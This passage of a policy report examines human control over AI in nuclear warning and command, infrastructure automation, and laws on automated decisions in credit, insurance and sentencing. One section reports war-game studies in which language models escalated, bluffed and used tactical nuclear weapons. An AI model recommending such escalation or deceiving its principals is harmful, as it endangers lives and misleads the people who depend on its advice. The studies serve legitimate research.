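Russia joined part of these talks for the first time. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on the same day, and Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, reports that they pledged dialogue to reduce nuclear risks. AP called the agreements modest. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February, and China has little reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller. Four months earlier, the Arms Control Association had found no active discussions among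 the major nuclear states about putting the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

### What happens before the president decides

Before a president decides whether to launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. Computers combine the readings, and duty officers judge whether an attack is real. Commanders then brief the president and present options, the president chooses, and other officers authenticate the order and send it to the crews. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and much less if a submarine fires it from near the coast. By the time the president hears of the attack, perhaps ten minutes or fewer remain to decide.

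Petrov's false alarm, the most famous failure of this process, occurred at its first stage. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The system signaled the launch of one American missile, then four more. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system, so he told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. Ground radars never detected any missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

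Petrov could not launch nuclear weapons himself; his job was to inform the people who could. If a machine had held his post and reported the alarm as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to use nuclear weapons, so the arrangement would not have broken the Lima promise, had it existed. The 2022 paper would have required a human in his post, if judging the alarm counts as an action "critical to informing" the decision.

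AI might do such a job better than most officers, and the case for using it deserves some arithmetic. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, that the system never misses one, and that it raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.0001),

or about 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the answer depends on the circumstances as well as on the machine:

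| Daily chance of a real attack | Daily chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (calm) | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (calm) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

Even if an AI cut false alarms a hundredfold, half of its alarms in calm times would still be false. The same alarm would be far more credible in a crisis. Someone has to choose the figure in the first column, and that choice is a political judgment about what the other side intends. Petrov made a rough version of this judgment when he asked why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

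Better warning systems may also weaken the human check, because officers who rarely see an alarm get little practice in doubting one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, cautions that AI warning systems might reach false conclusions that appear accurate, because people cannot see how the systems reached them. Petrov could count the missiles on his display and find the number odd, but he would have had less to question if the screen had shown only "attack, 99% confidence".

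The next stage is data fusion, which combines several sources into one picture. Satellites and radars work on different physical principles, so sunlight on a cloud should not fool both. If each independently raised a false alarm on one day in 10,000, both would do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. But this protection is lost if one model processes both streams and has a fault that affects both. A fused display can also hide disagreement between the sources, so that a commander does not learn that the radars have detected nothing.

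Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, worries in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that leaves out more creative ones, and that stress will leave them prone to automation bias. If a president sees three options and waiting for radar data is not among them, the president still legally makes the decision, but only among options that someone or something else has chosen. Human staff officers write such menus now and have blind spots too, but a president can ask them what they left out and why.

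Targeting also affects leaders' options. The estimated deaths from a "limited" strike depend on the planner's choice of targets and the model's assumptions, and a low estimate makes the strike easier to order. Kimball points out that AI could also lead to nuclear war through conventional weapons, if autonomous weapons following targeting plans made with AI hit an opponent's nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. None of the launch pledges covers that strike, since the attacker uses no nuclear weapon and the victim's leaders decide for themselves to respond.

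### Perimeter and the argument for a dead hand

Automation may also play a part in a launch after a country's leaders have been killed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed its leadership. The journalist David Hoffman tells its history in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Designers considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet leadership rejected it. The version that entered service in 1985 was meant to be activated by senior leaders in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the high command, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the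 system was still in service.

Perimeter left the launch decision to human officers, but a machine determined when they gained that power and supplied nearly all their information. A pledge to keep humans in control of the decision would permit the same design today.

Perimeter may have made it easier for leaders to wait, because a leader who is sure of retaliation has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. In 2019 the American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new missiles were shortening the time for a response so much that the United States should consider an automated system of its own. Their concern about time is reasonable, but their remedy would remove the person who can notice that an alarm makes no sense, at the moment when a false alarm would do the most harm. Forces that can survive a first strike, such as submarines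 at sea, also assure retaliation without giving a machine any part in the decision.

### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have tested what AI systems would choose if they did make such decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), language models played the governments of eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three starting situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack). All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and on rare occasions used nuclear weapons. The worst behaviour came from a version of GPT-4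 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

Those models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced its intended action and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and simulated accidents could escalate an action beyond what the model had chosen. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent, even when it was losing, though some reduced the level of violence.

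Payne's games show more about language models as advisers than about machines in charge, since no government has proposed letting a chatbot run a war. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive under a deadline. A ministry that tested such a model without a deadline could therefore approve it and then receive different advice in a real crisis, when time is short. The models also produced long reasoning about deception and the other side's beliefs, so such an adviser could sound persuasive while recommending a strike.

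The experiments are good evidence that a model's behaviour can change with framing and time limits, but the rates are poor evidence of how often a real adviser would recommend a launch. A model may treat the deaths in a game as fictional, and giving players a ladder of nuclear options and telling them to prevail encourages escalation. Different instructions might produce different results. Payne's study had only 21 games, and its models are no longer the newest. The results also don't show that AI is worse than people, which would require human experts to play the same games under the same rules. Human players in war games also sometimes use nuclear weapons, though real leaders have not done so since 1945.

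### Where else a line could go

Specialists have suggested limits that would cover more than the final launch decision. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025), presenters at a workshop on AI and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) worried less about outputs that people can check without time pressure than about outputs that support a rapid decision and that nobody has time to check. This distinction would allow AI to schedule maintenance or help draft plans in peacetime, but would put much stricter limits on AI assessments of an incoming strike. It depends on whether a human check can work, rather than on who makes the decision. But the participants knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to these systems.

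*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that states limit themselves, because agreements on AI are hard to verify, and that they use AI to improve human oversight. For instance, a system might search for reasons to doubt an alarm. Its mistakes would tend to delay a launch, which is easier to recover from than launching by mistake, unless the attack is real.

Kimball proposes a formal commitment by the major nuclear states, ideally a binding one. He also suggests automated "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. His other proposal, which has little to do with AI, is for states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, so that a president would have hours instead of minutes to examine a warning. This would strengthen human control far more than another statement about keeping humans in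 the loop, but a government would have to accept losing some of its land-based missiles before it knew for certain that an attack had begun.

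## Should AI be barred from running power, water and other infrastructure on its own?

Automatic systems already control much of a power grid without human approval. Supply has to match demand from one second to the next, and operators could not approve every adjustment. Reserving all of these actions for people would cause the blackouts the rule was meant to prevent, so a ban on AI in infrastructure has to specify which automatic actions it covers, and that depends on how a plant works.

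### The layers of control

Engineers use the term operational technology for the computers that sense and move physical equipment, as distinct from office systems that handle purchasing and staffing. At a waterworks, sensors measure pressure and flow. A local controller, usually a small, rugged computer, compares each reading with a target, called a setpoint, and speeds up or slows down a pump. Control-room software known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects readings from many sites, shows them to operators and lets them change the setpoints. Protective devices operate separately from these systems. A protective relay, for example, opens a circuit breaker when the current gets dangerously high, whatever the controllers and operators are doing.

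AI can forecast tomorrow's demand, advise an operator to start a second pump, choose the setpoints that ordinary controllers follow, or work the pumps and valves directly. The last two are closed-loop control if no person approves the change, because the system then senses, decides and acts by itself. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, plants typically use predictive models in operations and language models in the office. But some newer local controllers also run small pre-trained models to spot faults, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state.

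How much time there is to act determines whether a person could approve the action first. On a power grid, the times are roughly these:

| Task | Time available | Who or what usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a short circuit | About a tenth of a second | Relay and circuit breaker |
| Correct the grid's frequency | Seconds | Generators and control software |
| Send power around a failed line | Minutes | Operators and some automatic switches |
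| Plan which power stations run tomorrow | Hours | Software and planners |

Human approval is impossible for the first two tasks and practical for the last one. Most of the debate about AI concerns tasks in between.

### How advice became control in Google's data centres

The cooling of Google's data centres is a well-documented case of authority passing from operators to an AI. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past readings of temperatures, pump speeds, setpoints and other data from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted how much energy the building would use for each unit that reached the computers. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could reject advice that would breach operating limits. In a live test, following the advice cut cooling energy by 40% and total overhead, meaning all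 the energy that did not go to the computers, by 15%.

At that stage, people checked the recommendations and carried them out. Operators said they had learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but that following its advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) reported that the system by then controlled cooling directly in several data centres.

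It read the sensors and chose new actions every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Spending one minute checking each choice would have taken operators nearly five hours a day at every site. This explains their complaint, which would recur wherever a rule required approval for frequent, routine changes.

Google added eight safeguards. The AI discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked them again before carrying them out. If the AI broke a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also switch from AI mode back to the older fixed rules at any time.

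Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began, and about 30% better nine months later. The advisory system's 40% was higher, but it came from a different test and measure. Gamble and Gao explain that they had confined the autonomous system to a narrower operating range for safety, which reduced the savings somewhat. The published figures therefore do not show that taking operators out of the loop saved energy, though it clearly saved the operators' time.

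Gamble and Gao also planned to widen the operating range as the technology matured. Every step was reasonable, and the operators requested the most important one. A rule allowing only decision support would have stopped that step, but the people needed to enforce it would have had a daily reason to want it removed.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the claims about Google's system. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports criticism that the claimed 40% saving was neither peer reviewed nor reproducible, and cites a later system that saved 14–21% in a working data centre. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, because no public primary source establishes what kind of controller it was. A regulator who wanted to ban a particular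 type of AI would also have trouble establishing which type a system used, so it would be better to base the rule on what the system can change.

The same survey describes a more cautious design, which researchers tested with the building-management company Trane on the cooling plants of two commercial buildings. The AI recommended setpoints, and the existing controllers tracked them. When no available action was safe, the AI handed control back to the building's usual operating sequence. The survey treats the results as evidence from two live experiments, not from a lasting, wide deployment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise finds that evidence from real deployments lags behind the algorithms.

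### What AI runs in 2026

Public information about AI in grids and waterworks is patchy, but it suggests that language models have little direct control over them. *SB 1011* (April 2026), the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis of a bill on AI in utilities, described power companies' use of generative AI as "nascent". It gave the example of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, where a system searches documents to help staff prepare regulatory filings. The great majority of utilities' automated systems use older methods. Telephone networks have long adjusted some of their own settings, such as when a phone switches between masts, also mostly through conventional software.

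A water company could also give AI control of its equipment without deciding to, by replacing a worn-out controller. The CISA guidance notes that suppliers increasingly build AI into their devices, some of which need an internet connection to work, and expects "intelligent devices" that can modify how equipment is controlled. It advises operators to write contracts that require suppliers to give details of any embedded AI and let operators switch it off. A ban would also depend on those details, because operators cannot comply with a limit on software they do not know they have.

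### What the rules and proposals forbid

The broadest proposal, from the Center for AI Safety, is to keep AI out of critical infrastructure, at least until the AI is shown to be safe. The proposal does not specify how to treat the automation that grids already use.

The CISA guidance is more specific but voluntary. It tells operators to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, and it states that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants. Its reasons are that models lose accuracy as conditions drift away from their training data, language models invent plausible falsehoods, and an active system's errors can escalate before operators notice them. It also warns that workers who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand, which would make a return to manual control less useful in an emergency. For systems that only advise,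 it recommends sending data out of the plant without giving the AI lasting access to the network inside, which would physically prevent the AI from controlling equipment.

The EU's AI Act does not ban AI control of infrastructure. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of these systems have duties that include managing risks and designing for human oversight. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

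The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "safety component" narrowly. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, so a system that only improves efficiency or cost does not qualify. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, as is an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre. AI systems that forecast electricity demand, or grid imbalances every 15 minutes, are not high-risk, even though the Commission accepts that errors in the imbalance forecasts could affect grid stability and interrupt supply. Google's cooling system would probably not be high-risk either, because it optimised energy use while separate controls enforced the limits.

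The Commission reasons that an optimiser can do little physical harm if independent safety equipment is in place. This reasoning works well for one site, but an optimiser that commands many sites could push all of them past their limits together. The safety equipment would then shut every site down, leaving the region without water or power.

Two parts of the draft do address small steps. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a human, and it cannot split one system into modules that look harmless, because the Commission would assess linked components and agents as a whole. But the draft limits the rule to operators that a member state has identified as critical, and it leaves safety components in nuclear energy production to nuclear law.

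In the United States, such rules have weakened on the way to becoming law in Montana and California. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Legislators removed that requirement by amendment. The final text, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), only requires an operator to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. A plan written to meet federal requirements is enough.

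Even that duty has gaps. The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) covers AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but does not define the phrase. It also excludes technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in natural language if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. A chatbot that told operators which valves to close might therefore fall outside the law, even though its advice could determine what they did.

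A 2025 California bill, SB 833, covered state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure and passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 833*, 2025). Its main requirement was that staff monitor the AI in real time and review and approve its proposed actions before execution, with some qualification (BillTrack50, *CA SB833*). The bill stalled in the Assembly, where a committee held it again on 13 August 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 833*).

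Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a second bill, SB 1011, for electricity and gas companies in February 2026. SB 1011's first version would have barred any "high-risk automated decision system" from acting independently and required a person to approve each of its outputs. Companies would also have had to run a new system in a trial mode for 18 months, with people approving every change.

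The bill exempted spam filters and calculators but not the devices that protect the grid. The Senate committee's analysis found that the bill would cover automatic reclosers, gas shut-off valves, wildfire models and SCADA systems, and could stop utilities from meeting existing wildfire safety standards. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems.

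Legislators then narrowed the bill to AI models. An intermediate version required reviewers to have relevant expertise, enough time and information, and freedom to reject the AI's output without penalty. The amended text of 18 May, which GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) reproduces, dropped those conditions and would instead have had the state's utilities regulator set rules by 2028 for human approval of high-risk or safety-sensitive uses. On 28 May, McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file.

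| Rule or proposal | What AI may not do without a person | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Control infrastructure where shutting it down would be extremely costly | Proposal |
| CISA and partners, 2025 | Actively control equipment, as a general caution | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | No general ban; protective AI needs human oversight | Duties start in December 2027 |
| Montana, as introduced | Keep control when people want it back | Removed before passage |
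| Montana, as enacted | Nothing; the operator needs a risk policy | Law |
| California SB 833 | Carry out actions on state-run infrastructure | Held in committee |
| California SB 1011, first version | Carry out any high-risk output | Replaced by amendment |
| California SB 1011, May 2026 | Whatever the regulator decides | Inactive |

### Relays, reactor trips and reclosers

Any total ban would face the same drafting problem as California. When a tree falls on a power line, a relay has to cut the current long before a person could read an alarm. In a typical pressurised-water nuclear reactor, four separate channels measure conditions such as temperature and pressure, and the reactor shuts down if two of them detect a reading outside the set limits. The system cuts power to the electromagnets that hold up the control rods, and gravity drops the rods into the core within a few seconds. A loss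 of power has the same effect.

People trust automatic safety devices such as protective relays because they are simple. Engineers can feed a relay a test current and check that it trips at the right level. It has one job and its own sensors, and it does not look for better ways to do the job. Human intervention can make matters worse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically to cool the reactor, but operators who misread the instruments cut back the flow, and part of the core melted.

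An exemption for anything that only shuts equipment down would not cover the automatic recloser, one of the devices California's utilities wanted to protect. A recloser cuts the power when it detects a fault, but it also restores power if the fault has cleared. Restoring power to a broken line in dry grass can cause a fire, so utilities often disable reclosing in dangerous weather. Reclosers are still useful because many faults last only a moment, and a fixed rule limits how many times they may try to restore power.

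Exempting everything that is not AI doesn't work either, since definitions vary so much. The CISA guidance counts some fixed control logic and some safety shutdown systems as AI that does not use machine learning. A rule would do better to describe the properties that make a device trustworthy:

| System | Fixed rule that engineers can test fully | Few possible actions | Limited area |
|---|---|---|---|
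| Protective relay | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Reactor trip | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic recloser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI cooling one data centre | No | No | Yes |
| AI optimising a whole grid | No | No | No |

A workable rule could let any device in the first three rows act without approval. A system that learned its behaviour from data, or that chooses among many actions, could adjust equipment only at a limited number of sites. People would set limits on those adjustments, and a separate, simple device would enforce them. Only a person could widen the limits or add a site. Under this rule, an AI could run the cooling at one data centre, but an AI that optimised the whole grid could only recommend a plan for operators to approve.

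The rule could let a learned system trigger protective shutdowns but never block or delay one triggered by a simple device. For example, the system might trip a pump after detecting a vibration that a simple sensor had missed. False alarms would still cost money and distract operators, so the limit on how many sites a model may stop without approval would apply here too.

### The price of a ban and the danger of shared control

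Banning AI from running infrastructure on its own would give up real efficiency gains, but these are often smaller than headlines suggest. Suppose a data centre's computers draw 100 megawatts and its cooling and other overheads draw another 12. DeepMind's reported 15% cut in overhead would save 1.8 megawatts, or 1.6% of the site's total. A ban on closed-loop control, in which the AI acts without human approval, would lose only the part of that saving that operators could not get by following the AI's advice. The larger drawback is the labour of checking that advice. If a model proposed changes every five minutes at 1,000 pumping stations, and each check took a minute, the checks would take 4,800 hours a day. That would occupy 600 people on eight-hour shifts, who would probably soon stop looking closely.

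Approving plans instead of individual moves would avoid most of this drawback. An operator could approve a day's pumping schedule in the morning, with a range for each station, and let ordinary controllers follow it. This would suit water systems, whose tanks store hours of supply, better than power grids during a storm. When several lines fail within minutes, an AI that rerouted power in seconds might keep a hospital running while a dispatcher was still reading the alarms. A ban would harm people most in such emergencies, and a local exemption with fixed limits would preserve much of the benefit of letting AI act quickly.

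These drawbacks must be weighed against the danger of a fault that many sites share, which can occur even without advanced AI. In August 2016, short circuits on power lines near a wildfire in southern California led solar plants to drop about 1,200 megawatts of output within moments. Many of their inverters, the devices that convert solar power for the grid, had misread the brief disturbance as a collapse in the grid's frequency and disconnected. Adding a short delay to the settings fixed that problem. A learned model used at hundreds of sites could contain a similar fault that would be much harder to find by inspection.

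Grid operators keep enough reserves to cover the sudden failure of their largest plant or connection. In continental Europe, they plan for a loss of 3,000 megawatts. A regulator could use the same figure to cap the capacity that any one AI model may control without human approval. The cap would count every site using the model, whoever owned it, because a fault in the model could affect all of them at once.

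Such a cap would also apply to systems that people don't usually think of as infrastructure. A million home batteries of five kilowatts each add up to 5,000 megawatts. If one company's AI decided when all of them charged, a single mistake could change demand by more than the reserve. Each household would have handed over control of only its own battery, and the Commission's draft would probably not class the AI as high-risk because it would be optimising costs.

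## Where does the law already require a human decision in credit, insurance, trading and courts?

Laws that reserve decisions for people are older than modern AI. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. The European Union adopted a broader rule in its data protection directive of 1995 and strengthened it in the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR covers loans, jobs, insurance and public benefits, and courts have had to work out what it forbids.

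### The parts of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated the existence of a decision, its basis solely in automated processing, and its legal or similarly significant effect as three conditions that must all be met. The court also called the article a "prohibition in principle", so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

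In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether nominal human review is enough to avoid the GDPR's restrictions on "solely" automated decisions. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court required Uber to prove that this review was meaningful. It found that Uber had not shown the staff's role to be much more than symbolic, and treated several of the closures as solely automated.

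A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when an authority stops a housing benefit. European regulators' guidance treats the refusal of credit, a job, a university place or medical care as similarly significant, but usually not targeted advertising. The stakes can be small. In a later Austrian case, the courts applied the rules on automated decisions to a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month.

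The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The Court of Justice has held that national laws authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same rights. Tighter limits apply to health data, ethnic origin and other sensitive information.

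How much Article 22 prohibits depends largely on the meaning of "necessary". A bank can always hire loan officers, so on a strict reading automation is hardly ever necessary. Regulators come close to this view in their guidance, rejecting the exception wherever a less intrusive method would work. But they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to sift them. On that reasoning, an organisation could qualify for the exception simply because it has grown.

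### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

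If the court had accepted that argument, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but had not formally decided anything, and the lender that refused the loan generally would not know. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges warned that treating the score as mere preparation would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22.

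SCHUFA therefore needed its own exception. The German court doubted that national law provided one, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

The ruling depends on whose judgment settles the outcome rather than who signs the decision, and it relies on evidence a regulator can count. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to a bank and it refuses 970. That pattern shows that the score largely determines the result, but not why. The loan officers may be deferring to the score, or they may have checked each case and found the score accurate, but the effect on the applicant is the same.

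But the judges set no threshold. If the bank's officers approved another 100 of those applicants, the bank would still refuse 870, and its lawyers could argue that the score no longer played the determining role. The judges also did not say how far their reasoning extends beyond credit, for example to software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter. That reasoning seems to apply wherever people follow a supplier's output nearly every time.

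The Austrian phone case settled what a company must explain, after a mobile operator turned a customer away because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the applicant could not understand it. A company might instead explain how different data would have changed the result, for instance that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

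A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law may not exclude such information from disclosure as a rule. An explanation can help a person challenge the decision by exposing a wrong entry or an odd criterion. But it arrives after the refusal, and a customer may decide that a €10 contract is not worth challenging the refusal over.

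### Changes in Britain and the EU

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's legal reference page *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

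The same Act removed most of the prohibition. Companies may now generally let software make significant decisions, except where sensitive data is involved. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. In effect, Britain moved from requiring a human decision to offering a human review afterwards. If a lender's software refuses 10,000 people and 3% of them ask for a review, its staff will review 300 refusals and the rest will stand.

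The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, reproduces the text. Under the proposal, software could make a significant decision "only where" one of the existing exceptions applied, which is close to how the Court of Justice already reads Article 22. The important change was to the contract exception, which would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", so it would no longer count against a bank that a loan officer could have made the decision.

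Member states removed the whole amendment from the first compromise text, which EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By May the idea had returned in the recitals, the introductory passages that guide how an EU law is interpreted. The Council of the EU's draft (2026) stated that a company may let software decide even if a human could have made the decision. The Presidency's note of 11 June, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), left that recital unchanged and did not list automated decisions among the package's GDPR reforms.

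A recital has less force than an article, but judges can use it to interpret the law. In the SCHUFA case, they used one to interpret "decision" broadly and to spell out the safeguards that national laws must contain. They could use a new recital to interpret "necessary" loosely.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Tomas Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position, which he expects in February. Article 22 applies as before until the institutions pass a final text.

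The AI Act's human-oversight duty, in Article 14, is on a separate timetable. A person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its outputs and stop it. A separate provision requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and helping judges research and apply the law.

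Article 14 does not generally require a person to make the decision. A lender could comply while letting software decide every application, as long as a competent employee could step in, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply. The amending regulation that postponed the duties for infrastructure also delayed Article 14's requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. For now, the GDPR is a European loan applicant's main protection against automated refusal.

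### Medical insurance in the United States

American lawmakers have generally not required a human decision on credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, software may refuse a loan, but the lender must be able to give the applicant specific reasons. Several states do require a human decision when a medical insurer refuses to pay for a treatment it considers medically unnecessary.

Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity, though it may still approve a request. Only a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional competent in the clinical issues may determine medical necessity, and they must consider the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation.

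Other states have drawn the line in different places:

| Law | Restriction | What software may still do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity | Approve care, and analyse cases for the clinician |
| Texas SB 815, September 2025 | Reviewers may not use it to make a denial, "wholly or partly" | Administrative support and fraud detection |
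| Nebraska LB 77, January 2026 | An algorithm may not be the "sole basis" of a denial | Recommend a denial |
| Arizona HB 2175, July 2026 | A medical director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | Recommend a denial |

California's statute also contains the phrase "in whole or in part", but there it describes how far the case depends on medical necessity, while similar words in Texas describe the software's share in the decision. A California doctor may therefore start from the software's proposed denial if the doctor then considers the patient's records, but a Texas insurer has a harder time defending that practice. Nebraska's "sole basis" has the same weakness as "solely" in the GDPR, because one additional reason in the file may be enough to comply. Arizona's rule does not depend on defining AI and would apply equally to a recommendation from a junior nurse.

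None of this wording ensures that the clinician examines the case rather than signing after a few seconds. Regulators can inspect insurers' use of these tools, and the Texas law explicitly lets the state's insurance commissioner audit that use at any time. However, the best-known disputes have come from patients' lawsuits under older law rather than from penalties under the new statutes.

In one of those lawsuits, filed in Minnesota in 2023, families alleged that UnitedHealth had used a tool called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care against doctors' advice. The company denied that the tool made coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claim proceed, because the insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. An insurer's promise of a human decision can thus be enforceable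 even where no statute requires one.

State laws also leave large gaps, because federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work. In January 2026 the federal government began using contractors with AI tools to screen certain treatments in six states under traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older people. As under similar state laws, a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. But the government pays the contractors a share of the spending they prevent, so they earn more when the clinicians they employ agree with a proposed refusal.

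### Judges

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the result and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept the program's workings secret.

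In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider risk scores, for example when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. But judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the "determinative" factor. They must also receive written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned its accuracy for minority offenders.

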